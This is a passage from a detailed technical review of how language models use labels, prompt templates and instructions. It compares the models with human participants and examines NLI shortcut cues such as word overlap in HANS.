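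Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found the same problem with weak models and hard tasks. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did little better than guessing on RTE, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. The 70-billion-parameter model did worse with random labels on all nine datasets, including RTE. Kossen and colleagues add that Min and colleagues mostly used smaller models, stopped at 16 examples and looked only at final answers. Random labels often make a model less confident in the right answer before they change its answer.

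Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have appeared in the pretraining data: identifying which of two co-authors had written a private message. Llama 2 models learned it from examples in the input, so in-context learning can do more than call up a familiar task. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separate recognising a known task from learning a new mapping. Recognition works even with random labels and doesn't improve with larger models or more examples, while learning a new mapping improves with both. Min and colleagues' finding is thus mostly about recognition, which was nearly all that many of their models could do.

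### Flipped and unrelated labels

A model loses nothing by ignoring random labels, because they contain no rule, but consistently reversed labels do contain one. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per label with every label flipped, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and the reverse. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should score well below 50%.

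OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped answer more than three quarters of the time. The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, also followed the examples more often than not, while small models hardly changed their answers. The original GPT-3 fell only to about 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but they count GPT-3 as a "small" model, despite its 175 billion parameters, because it behaved like one. The sizes of OpenAI's later models weren't public. PaLM is better evidence, since its three versions differ only in size.

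When the labels are "foo" and "bar", a model doesn't have to override their usual meanings, and large models lost little accuracy. RTE was one of the hardest tasks with these labels. The versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters stayed near chance, but the version with 540 billion did well. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored more than 80% with eight examples per label.

Instruction tuning raised the smallest PaLM model's average with unrelated labels by 9.6 points, but it made models of every size less likely to follow flipped labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues infer that it strengthens models' reliance on the usual meaning of label words more than their ability to learn new mappings. This might help explain why T0, which is also instruction-tuned, learned so slowly when the answer words were reversed, but it wouldn't explain T0's trouble with "cat" and "dog".

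Later work describes the result as a balance between two influences. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures how strongly models with 3 to 4 billion parameters prefer one label word to the other after twelve examples of each. Let $d$ be the preference that comes from the demonstrated mapping and $m$ the preference that comes from the words' usual meaning. The total is then roughly

$$
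\begin{aligned}
\text{natural labels:} &\quad d + m \\
\text{unrelated labels:} &\quad d \\
\text{flipped labels:} &\quad d - m
\end{aligned}
$$

with positive values favouring the answer that the examples demonstrate. In all three models, both parts came to between 2.2 and 2.9 nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm of the odds. At 2.5 nats each, natural labels give odds of about 150 to 1 for the right word and unrelated labels about 12 to 1. With flipped labels the two parts cancel and the model is left close to even odds.

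In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) found something close to this for reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, after eight examples. The last column shows how often the model's answers matched the flipped rule.

| Dataset | Correct examples | Flipped examples | Followed flipped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
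| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |

Krishna Kumar concludes that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't override the meaning of label words, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it is always zero. The accuracies support a weaker conclusion, because on reviews one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the model was still moving towards the flipped rule at eight examples.

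The prompts in this experiment also began with an instruction, such as to classify the review as POS or NEG, which the flipped examples contradict. A model that kept labeling good reviews positive would count as failing to learn from the examples, but it would be following the instruction. The result reflects both sources of information about the task and doesn't show which one the model understood. Jerry Wei and colleagues avoided most of this conflict by marking the examples only with "Input" and "Output".

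Other recent results make a fixed size threshold doubtful. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on one group of tasks. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) finds that models frequently switch during pretraining between following flipped examples and keeping the labels' usual meaning. Larger models followed the examples more often on IMDB, but if an experiment tests only one finished model of each size, any of those models could have stopped training at a point when its behavior was unusual.

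A model can also learn new labels from examples while doing poorly with familiar ones. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tests four commercial models on photographs from four classes. With arbitrary labels, all four improved as examples were added, reaching 50% to 89% accuracy after eight, where guessing would give 25%. But one of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 88% to 12% on the ordinary labels after a few examples.

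### From frozen weights to fine-tuning

Jerry Wei and colleagues consider their results similar to Webson and Pavlick's, with the crucial difference that their own models' weights stayed fixed. This difference matters most when the labels are random. A frozen model can still answer from what it learned in pretraining, whatever labels appear in its input. Fine-tuning penalises a model whenever its output differs from the training label, so random labels would train it away from the right answers. Min and colleagues' result therefore doesn't imply that fine-tuning ALBERT on random labels would barely reduce its accuracy. Webson and Pavlick kept every label assignment consistent, even when the words were arbitrary or reversed.

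Kossen and colleagues found that frozen models shown flipped labels usually levelled off before they fully adopted the reversed rule, and that extra instructions helped but didn't solve the problem. Fine-tuning keeps changing the weights, so the model should eventually learn a consistent rule, as it did when Le Scao and Rush used first names as answer words on MNLI, though it's unclear how many examples this takes for flipped labels.

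Both methods start from pretrained weights that already connect words such as "yes" and "positive" with certain kinds of text, and the flipped-label studies confirm that this connection can be strong. However, its strength in a recent left-to-right model is weak evidence of its strength in ALBERT, a much smaller masked model.

The frozen models show that not all language models have T0's difficulty with "cat" and "dog". Code-davinci-002 learned RTE with "foo" and "bar" from 16 examples in its input, whereas T0 3B struggled to reach 60% after fine-tuning on 64. The two models differ in size, training and method of learning, and neither team fine-tuned a very large model on arbitrary words, so it is unclear whether T0 was too small to learn the new words quickly or whether fine-tuning is a slow way to teach them.

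## Would a person do worse with the wrong instruction?

Webson and Pavlick measured accuracy but drew a conclusion about understanding. To connect the two, in 2021 they compared the models with an imagined person reading the same templates. Two years later, they and two colleagues showed the templates to several hundred real people, and part of the argument failed.

### The argument step by step

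Webson and Pavlick describe an experimenter who gives someone a reasonably easy task. If that person understands instructions, they should do better with an informative instruction than when the experimenter misleads them, makes irrelevant small talk or says nothing. The argument has four steps:

1. A person who understands instructions is more accurate with an instructive template than with a misleading, irrelevant or null one.
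2. A model that uses templates as people use instructions should therefore show the same three differences.
3. Most models don't show all three.
4. Most models therefore don't use templates as people use instructions.

The argument is valid, and if people show all three differences, the absence of just one in models is enough for the conclusion. Once the models had examples to learn from, the difference most clearly missing was between instructive and irrelevant templates. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that an irrelevant sentence would make a person do worse.

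Webson and Pavlick had no data showing that a person would do worse with the wrong instruction. They modelled their reasoning on an argument from studies of word order, that a model's success on normal sentences proves little if it also succeeds on scrambled ones. In one of those studies, Sinha and colleagues tested human experts, who did far worse than RoBERTa on NLI pairs with shuffled words. For their prompt templates, Webson and Pavlick relied on intuition instead. For example, they found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% after reading a remark about Middle English.

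The conclusion is also narrower than "models don't understand". Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which is treating any difference from the human strategy as a lack of competence. They argue that a network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use another method. By the same reasoning, a model could use instructions reliably without using them as people do. But a model that uses instructions reliably should at least do the instructed task, so this defence doesn't apply to a model that judges entailment when given a template about grammar.

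### Competence and compliance

A reader who understands an instruction may still gain nothing from it, either because the task is too hard or because the reader ignores the instruction. Webson and Pavlick call the first a lack of competence and the second a lack of compliance.

Competence is mainly a problem in the zero-shot setting, so Webson and Pavlick rely on comparisons after a few examples. That answers the objection about competence but weakens the premise that a person would do worse with the wrong instruction, because labelled examples also show what the task is. Someone who has seen 32 labelled pairs may no longer need an instruction, so we can't assume a bad one would still make them do worse.

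The instruction-tuned models largely avoid this problem, since they can do NLI without examples. With no examples, the two larger models did significantly better with instructions than with irrelevant templates. So in the setting least affected by this problem, the models came closest to the pattern Webson and Pavlick expected of people.

Webson and Pavlick respond to the objection that models may only ever take shortcuts in NLI by citing reasonably good results on HANS, a challenge set built to expose such shortcuts. Those results come only from preliminary experiments.

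On compliance, Webson and Pavlick argue that a model that ignored its templates would perform the same under all of them, and the models they tested didn't. This rules out a model that ignores everything, but not a reader who ignores only useless text. Such a reader would follow a proper instruction, skip a remark about zoning, and do the obvious task equally accurately in both cases. Differences in performance between templates also don't prove that the templates' meaning had an effect, because punctuation differed between the categories too and had a large effect on some models.

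A subtler version of the objection is that models can use surface cues in the data more easily than they can follow the template. Webson and Pavlick point out that, within each draw, every template came with the same examples and therefore the same cues, so cues alone can't explain why some templates worked better than others. That reply holds, but they concede that the wording may interact with the cues and could influence which patterns a model tends to learn, even if the model doesn't read the wording as an instruction.

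The same gap affects Webson and Pavlick's claim that performing differently across categories of template is necessary, though not sufficient, for understanding. If people who understand instructions perform just as well when an irrelevant sentence replaces the instruction, a model that does the same hasn't failed a test of understanding.

### The experiment with people

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave 22 lightly edited templates from the original study to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They received 597 responses and kept 504, after discarding 93 from people who finished all five questions in under 33 seconds. Workers earned 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

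Only each worker's first question counted as the test. The other four were controls. Two checked whether the worker could do NLI, and two checked whether they could do one of the misleading tasks. Workers received no feedback, so they answered the test question without having seen any examples, much as a model does in the zero-shot setting.

Each test item put one pair of sentences into one template. Webson and colleagues combined ten misleading templates with five pairs each, and the other twelve templates (five instructive, five irrelevant and two null) with twelve pairs each, for a total of 194 items. They chose easy pairs to measure the effect of the instruction rather than people's skill at NLI.

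For the misleading templates, they chose pairs on which the two tasks have opposite answers. One passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The template asks whether the passage shares lots of similar words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer to that question is yes, but the passage doesn't entail the sentence, so the NLI answer is no. A reader who always obeys the template therefore gets 0% accuracy on NLI, and one who always does NLI gets 100%.

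The original experiment had no such separation, so a fairly high score under the summary question, for example, didn't prove that a model had ignored the question.

Webson and colleagues gave the same items to four instruction-tuned models. T0++ was not trained on NLI, but Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, was. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

### What people did

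The table gives the NLI accuracies, in per cent, that Webson and colleagues report. Each figure is the median across the templates in a category. The last column gives the range of the medians for irrelevant and null templates.

| | Instructive | Misleading | Irrelevant and null |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.1 | 26.8 | 73.0–75.9 |
| T0++ | 83.3 | 60.0 | 70.8–79.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 50.0–54.2 |
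| GPT-3.5 | 83.3 | 60.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 30.0 | 66.7–70.8 |

People did almost as well with an irrelevant sentence, or with no added text, as with an instruction. With the remark about Middle English they scored 79%, although Webson and Pavlick had doubted that a person could reach 72%. The models scored between 67% and 83% with the same template, a difference of only two of the twelve pairs. The human figure comes from roughly 30 people and could easily be off by ten points. These results can't show whether people or models did better, but they do show that people can do the task without a relevant instruction.

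Webson and colleagues suggest that NLI is a kind of default task for people who get no useful instruction. The set-up encouraged this, because workers had read that each page would contain a yes-no question, and they then saw a passage, another sentence and two buttons marked "Yes" and "No". The obvious interpretation was that they should judge whether the passage supported the sentence. They did about as well with null templates, which had no quotation marks or question mark, as with irrelevant templates, which had both, so they didn't need the punctuation as a hint.

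Some of the workers may have learned this default from earlier jobs. Researchers have long used Mechanical Turk to build language datasets. When Webson and colleagues screened 66 workers for a side study, only 29 said they had never done a task for language research. Workers without that experience followed misleading instructions more strictly. Webson and colleagues considered the side study inconclusive and kept experienced workers in the main experiment.

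Misleading templates, by contrast, lowered people's median accuracy on NLI to 26.8%, because most people did the task the template named. When people were asked whether the passage had the same meaning as the second sentence, they scored 0 on NLI, so every one of them answered the question as written. Under the same template, T0++ scored 100% and Flan-T5 scored 60%. Across all the misleading templates, Flan-T5 gave the NLI answer most of the time, and T0++ and GPT-3.5 showed the same tendency less strongly.

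People scored only 78.1% on easy pairs with a proper instruction, and careless answers probably explain much of the shortfall. As a rough model, suppose that some workers guessed and the rest always answered correctly when given a proper instruction. A score of 78.1% then means that 44% guessed, which would add 22 points to the score in any category. The careful workers would have given the correct NLI answer only about 9% of the time under misleading templates, but 91% to 96% of the time under irrelevant and null templates. Guessing on this scale would also shrink the differences between categories, so a missing instruction may actually lower scores by closer to ten points than the two to five in the table.

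The control questions help to separate whether people could do NLI from whether they followed the instructions. Among the 384 workers who answered both NLI controls correctly, the pattern across templates was much the same, so poor NLI ability doesn't explain people's low scores under misleading templates. But only 238 of the 504 workers did the named task correctly on both of the other controls, so the abstract's claim that people follow misleading instructions "faithfully" is true of the typical answer but not of every worker.

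### What the models' results add

Webson and colleagues write that all the models resembled people under irrelevant templates. That is fair for T0++ and GPT-3.5, but Flan-T5 fell from 91.7% with instructions to between 50% and 54% in the last two categories, where guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4 lost at least 20 points. The 2021 paper expected a reader who understands instructions to do clearly better with an instruction than with an irrelevant sentence. Flan-T5 and GPT-4 would meet that standard, but people would not.

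Under misleading templates, GPT-4 came much closer to the human result than the other models did, with a median of 30%. Its scores varied widely across templates, and it scored 100% on NLI under the "same meaning" question, where people scored 0. Webson and colleagues suggest that more pretraining, better fine-tuning data and training on human feedback may explain GPT-4's closer match to people, but OpenAI had published too little about the model for them to tell.

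The scores for single templates are hard to interpret because most misleading templates had the same pair of answers for all five sentence pairs. Under "same meaning", for example, the right answer to the question was always no and the NLI answer was always yes. A model that always answered yes would therefore seem to ignore that instruction but follow the one about similar words perfectly, because the two answers were reversed there. GPT-4 can't have answered yes to everything, since it scored 91.7% on the instructive items, half of which called for a no. But a weaker tendency to say yes could account for some of its variation between templates. The control questions give some protection against this problem for people because they reversed the answers.

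### How people respond to feedback

Most of the original experiments trained models on labelled examples, so Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which people could learn. Each undergraduate answered 32 questions in a row under a single template, and the pilot used one template from each of the five original categories. Eight of them were told after each answer whether it was correct, which always meant correct for NLI, whatever the template asked. Others saw the same questions without feedback. The pilot had only one or two people per template, so it can show that people sometimes respond in a certain way but not how often.

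The student with the instructive template made no mistakes. The students who instead read in every question that single-family zoning is bad for American cities did almost as well, with or without feedback. One student who got no feedback was confused at first by the repetition, but decided that the statement "didn't seem relevant".

The paraphrase question misled the student who got no feedback. This student kept judging paraphrases and scored much lower on NLI. A student who did get feedback started by checking whether the second sentence captured all the major details of the passage, but soon worked out the real task from the labels, despite the instruction. The marking showed that the second sentence only had to follow from the passage, whereas a paraphrase has to match its whole meaning.

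The grammar question was harder to reconcile with the feedback. One student never settled on one reading of the question and answered partly by gut feeling. Another eventually concluded that the question should have been whether the statement was true given the paragraph. Even without feedback, students began to doubt the question because nearly every sentence was grammatical. One decided that "grammar" might also cover whether the statement was valid according to the text, and answered accordingly.

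These reactions undermine the first premise for fine-tuned models. With feedback, a person can learn NLI under a paraphrase question, so a model that does the same isn't behaving differently from a person. T0's results resemble the students' because it learned about as well under related questions as under instructions, but more slowly when the question was unrelated to NLI. ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5 did the opposite, and nothing in the pilot resembles that.

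The students' behaviour doesn't justify T0++'s zero-shot behaviour. The students reinterpreted the grammar question after seeing a run of sentences that made it pointless. T0++ received each pair separately, without that evidence, and still scored 78% on RTE with a template about grammar.

### What Webson and colleagues withdrew

Webson and colleagues withdrew the assumption that people need a relevant instruction to do well, and with it the criticism of models for succeeding with irrelevant ones. They call the earlier paper's assumptions oversimplified and write that this success is "likely more a feature than a bug". The measurements behind the best-known finding of 2021 still hold, but they no longer show a difference between models and people.

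They still claimed that people do worse with misleading instructions than with correct ones, and that T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 do "too well" with misleading ones. They also still assumed that people do better with an instruction than with no text at all, but the support for this is thin because the medians differ by at most five points.

The surviving argument is narrower than the original but better supported, because it now includes human data and uses items on which obeying the template and doing NLI lead to different answers. It applies to some instruction-tuned models in the zero-shot setting. It applies to GPT-4 only with qualification, and it has little bearing on fine-tuning on labelled examples.

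The experiment also covers only one underlying task. Webson and colleagues accept that NLI may be a more natural default than tasks such as sentiment analysis or judging paraphrases. They argue that this strengthens their result on misleading instructions, because people followed the template even though NLI was the obvious alternative. But it weakens the result for irrelevant sentences. If the hidden task were to decide whether the second sentence is longer than the first, people given a remark about zoning would surely do badly.

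### Fair comparisons

A comparison between people and models can mislead even when both see the same questions. Andrew Lampinen argued this in 2022 with a study of nested grammar, which Millière and Rathkopf describe. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested whether people and models could match a verb to a distant subject, as in "The keys that the man by the doors holds are old". People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences without context. When Lampinen added a few examples to the input, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

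Millière and Rathkopf call the extra burden on the models an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. With no examples in the prompt, a model has to work out that the text is a test. Lampinen points out that a question on the internet might plausibly be followed by a blank line for the answer, a joke about the question or some rambling.

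Webson and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using only models trained to answer questions. They also gave the GPT models a one-line introduction similar to the one the workers read. They made the human test as close to zero-shot as they could, though they admit this setup was contrived, since psychologists usually let people practise first. They agree with Lampinen that future studies should probably use a few examples, but argue that zero-shot results still count.

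Examples would not easily fix misleading instructions, however. Examples with NLI labels under a question about grammar would encourage the model to disregard the question, while examples with grammar labels would further encourage it to judge grammar. A fairer way to orient a model would be to show it several unrelated tasks in which the answers follow the instruction, and then the misleading template. Webson and colleagues didn't try this.

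The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies it to grammar tests in which researchers expect models to be nearly perfect but overlook people's mistakes. Webson and Pavlick instead underestimated how well people can guess what a questioner wants, and so mistook a human strength for a sign that models were unlike people.

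Human scores can also depend on small details of the test. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment in which people had outperformed models on puzzles about who kissed or greeted whom. Of 120 participants, half saw the statement and the question together and averaged 85.2%. The others couldn't go back to the statement once they saw the question, and averaged 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81%, between the two groups, and OpenAI's newer o1 model made no mistakes.

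Goldberg and colleagues consider the test without rereading more natural, but it isn't obviously a better match for a language model, which still has the statement in its input when it answers. For the same reason, Webson and colleagues were right to let workers see the passage and the question on one page.

### Tasks that have no default

The best way to test whether a reader uses an instruction is to choose a task that nobody could guess without one. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) did this, partly in response to Webson and Pavlick. In its benchmark, AmbiBench, each sentence has two features that could determine its label. Suppose "The researcher is in the museum" is labelled X and "The bear is in the meadow" is labelled Y. X could stand for a human subject or for an indoor location. An instruction can settle how to label "The researcher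 is in the meadow", which these examples leave open.

Tamkin and colleagues gave people and models two such examples and a third sentence to label. The instruction either named the feature or had the words "category withheld" in its place. People saw the same text as the models and typed their answers. Each person labelled only one test sentence, so they couldn't learn from one test to the next.

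When the instruction didn't name the feature, people scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. When it did, they scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, both large models trained with human feedback, came close. The other models did much worse, including smaller models trained with feedback and a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. So people rely heavily on an instruction when it tells them something they couldn't otherwise know, and by 2022 the best models did too.

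The exception among the six tasks supports the idea that people make a default assumption. When the hidden feature was whether the sentence contained a negation, people scored 100% even when they weren't told its name, while the models showed no preference for that feature. People apparently noticed "not" and assumed it mattered, much as the crowdworkers assumed that a yes-no question about two texts was about entailment.

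Tamkin and colleagues also tested learning from examples alone, using up to 20 sentences, each followed by the correct answer. text-davinci-002 significantly outperformed people, though both fell well short of an ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this superhuman, since their participants may have become tired or distracted over 20 questions. Still, real people again did worse than the imagined reader who works out a task quickly from a few trials.

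People are also sensitive to some of the wording changes that critics fault models for reacting to. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked people and five models to rate offensive comments and classify emotions under several versions of the same instruction. Changing the set of labels or its format noticeably changed the answers of both groups. Typing errors and reversed label order affected people less than models.

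Such results weaken one of Webson and Pavlick's criticisms, that models learn much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", because people may also respond differently to labels that mean nearly the same thing. But Li and colleagues measured shifts in opinion on subjective questions, not how fast anyone learned. They also chose the instructions they gave people partly by which ones had changed the models' answers most and least, which may exaggerate how much more sensitive models are than people.

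Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) also used tasks with conflicting answers in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, but tested only models. They told Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option in multiple-choice questions. On questions that it could answer, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still picked the right option 71% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. The largest, with 27 billion, did so at most 4.2% of the time. The 2023 crowdworkers gave the NLI answer to about 27% of the misleading items. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but it is no longer obvious that people follow instructions more faithfully than models do.

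## Do models fine-tuned with prompts learn the task or its surface cues?

A model may rely on surface cues to judge entailment whether or not it uses its instruction. Word overlap is the best-studied of these cues in NLI, and it would mislead a model on the Iraq pair.

### Word overlap and the HANS challenge set

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a challenge set built around this cue, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", where the money goes the other way. Both premises contain exactly the same words, so a model that only checks whether the hypothesis's words occur in the premise answers "entailment" both times and is wrong about the second.

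HANS also covers two narrower cues. In one, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "The actor danced". In the other, it is a complete clause of the premise, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "The artist slept". For each of the three cues, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence patterns where the cue gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each pattern. A model that always follows the cue scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. This averages to 50%, the same as guessing, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

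BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI with a classifier head, came close to that extreme. It was almost always right when the cue helped, but its accuracy was usually below 10% when the cue misled, and 0% when the two sentences only swapped subject and object. *UNMASK* (2026), which compares ways of removing such shortcuts, reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning still scores only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three kinds of misleading pair. One of the methods it tests raised these scores to 54.3%, 15.3% and 29.0%.

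McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training data. In MNLI's training set, they counted 2,158 full-overlap pairs that support the cue and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle those pairs with a separate rule about negation and still rely on overlap for the rest.

Few-shot training makes this problem worse. Counterexamples to the overlap rule are so rare among MNLI's almost 393,000 training pairs that only about one in thirty random samples of 48 pairs would contain one, and a sample of 1,536 would contain about one on average. The examples therefore provide almost no evidence for the correct rule over the overlap rule. A model's performance on HANS depends mostly on what it learned in pretraining and how fine-tuning changes that.

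### Better scores on the task, worse scores on the challenge set

Prompts might help a model avoid surface cues, since a model that needs fewer examples has fewer chances to pick up a dataset's quirks. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested this with RoBERTa-large in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. For NLI, they put a question mark and a blank between the two sentences and had the model fill the blank with "yes", "maybe" or "no". This template contains no instruction, so the experiment tests the fill-in-the-blank format, not the effect of a task description.

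They fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random draws at each size. The training data came from MNLI, SNLI and the duplicate-question dataset QQP, each of which had its own challenge set. PAWS, the set for QQP, contains pairs of questions that share their words but differ in meaning, and the Scramble Test is a similar challenge set for SNLI. The table gives median results, and those that involved training used 512 examples per label. The QQP and PAWS columns show F1, and the others show accuracy.

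| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt, fine-tuned | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Prompt, fine-tuned with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Classifier head, fine-tuned | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning raised every score on the ordinary test sets and lowered every score on the challenge sets. On HANS pairs with full word overlap, median accuracy reached 100% when the premise entailed the hypothesis and dropped below 10% when it did not. Other templates and training lengths gave similar results, so Utama and colleagues attribute the change to the number of training examples rather than the number of training steps. Prompting did little to prevent the drop, since fine-tuning with a classifier head instead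 gave scores only 0.3 to 2.8 points lower on the challenge sets.

Utama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pretraining, but their comparison overstates how much the model knew beforehand. They note that it scored higher on HANS than on MNLI before fine-tuning. However, HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so guessing gives 50% on HANS and only 33% on MNLI. The model was 13 points above chance on HANS and 18 above on MNLI. Fine-tuning then removed about 8 of the 13 points on HANS.

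It is also unclear whether the model lost the knowledge or stopped using it. A fine-tuned model might still give "yes" a slightly lower score when the actor and the judge swap roles, but answer "yes" anyway because training has made it strongly favour that answer whenever two sentences share their words. Accuracy would fall towards 50% whether the knowledge was lost or unused.

To limit the damage, Utama and colleagues penalised the model for moving its weights away from their pretrained values:

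$$L = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $\theta_i$ is the current value of a weight and $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms, shifting weight towards the usual loss as training goes on. Because the distance is squared, moving a weight twice as far from its pretrained value quadruples its penalty.

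The penalty raised HANS accuracy to 60.2%, recovering 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost, and lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. Because that drop is small, the gain on HANS can't come merely from the model having learned less. On PAWS and the Scramble Test, the penalty recovered only about a third of the loss. A cruder method, freezing the lower 18 of the network's 24 layers, raised HANS accuracy to 61.6% but lowered the MNLI score by almost 8 points and made the Scramble result worse.

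### Sixteen examples per label

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, used the same model and template with only 16 examples per label. After training on MNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 98.7% on the HANS pairs where the cue helps and 7.4% on those where it misleads. Such heavy reliance on the cue after 48 examples is surprising, because Utama and colleagues describe a gradual decline as training data grows. A sample that small rarely contains even one full-overlap pair, so the model must have extended a pattern from partly overlapping pairs, or built on a link that pretraining had already made between "yes" and texts that seem to agree.

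To test the effect of word order, Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words in the test sentences and kept the original labels. Shuffling removes the information about who did what to whom, so a model that relied on it should change many of its answers. With or without shuffling, the model labeled nearly every pair as entailment. Averaged over the three cues, its accuracy went from 7.4% to 8.9% on the misleading pairs and from 98.7% to 90.6% on the helpful ones.

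The model did better on misleading plain-overlap pairs when trained on SNLI, scoring 57.0%, compared with 9.3% when trained on MNLI. But there were only three runs, and the SNLI score has a standard deviation of 18 points. Scores on these pairs normally vary widely. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports accuracies from 5% to 55% on them for models that did about equally well on MNLI.

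Kavumba and colleagues also tested COPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. They looked at two kinds of cue. An answer-only cue reveals the answer through the wording of the two options, without the question. The other kind depends on both the question and the options. The table gives accuracy on test items with and without each cue.

| Training examples | Answer-only cue | No answer-only cue | Question-and-answer cue | No question-and-answer cue |
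|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.1 | 77.4 | 83.0 | 55.7 |
| 32 | 77.7 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 53.5 |
| 100 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 87.9 | 54.2 |

With 32 examples or fewer, the model did about as well without answer-only cues as with them, but by 100 examples the gap was almost 5 points. This is the paper's best evidence that small training sets can keep a model from learning a cue, and it contrasts sharply with the HANS result.

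The large gap for the second kind of cue is harder to interpret. Kavumba and colleagues found these cues by shuffling the words within each answer option and checking which items RoBERTa could still solve. It solved 78% of them. But shuffled words keep much of their meaning. A person who read that someone tipped a bottle could pick "poured" over "froze" in any word order. The items RoBERTa solved after shuffling may be easier, so a model that understood COPA fairly well would also do better on them.

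### A hypothesis-only score that is too high

NLI datasets have answer-only cues too. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced them to the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses and often made a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". A simple classifier given only the hypothesis scored 53.9% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Kavumba and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa and reported 90.1%.

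That 90.1% is about as high as RoBERTa scores when it sees both sentences. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced the harder dataset that Webson and Pavlick also used, reports 90.8% for RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI, and 91.0% with further data. If 90.1% were correct, seeing the premise would add less than one point, even though the task is to judge whether the hypothesis follows from it. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) got 54.3% from a word-counting classifier that saw only hypotheses, and 87.8% from the smaller RoBERTa-base with both sentences. A stronger hypothesis-only model should beat 54.3%, but is unlikely to do so by 36 points.

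The 71.9% that Kavumba and colleagues report for SNLI looks normal. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports 70% for RoBERTa-base on SNLI with part of the input and 91% with all of it. The problem therefore seems confined to the MNLI run. The premise may have stayed in the input by mistake, though this is a guess.

One of the two results that depend on the paper's 90.1% accuracy figure is the claim that 90.1% of MNLI pairs contain a cue in the hypothesis. This would be too high even if the accuracy were right, because a model also gets some pairs right by guessing. For example, if a model guesses at random among the three labels whenever there is no cue, an accuracy of 71.9% on SNLI means that about 58% of pairs contain one.

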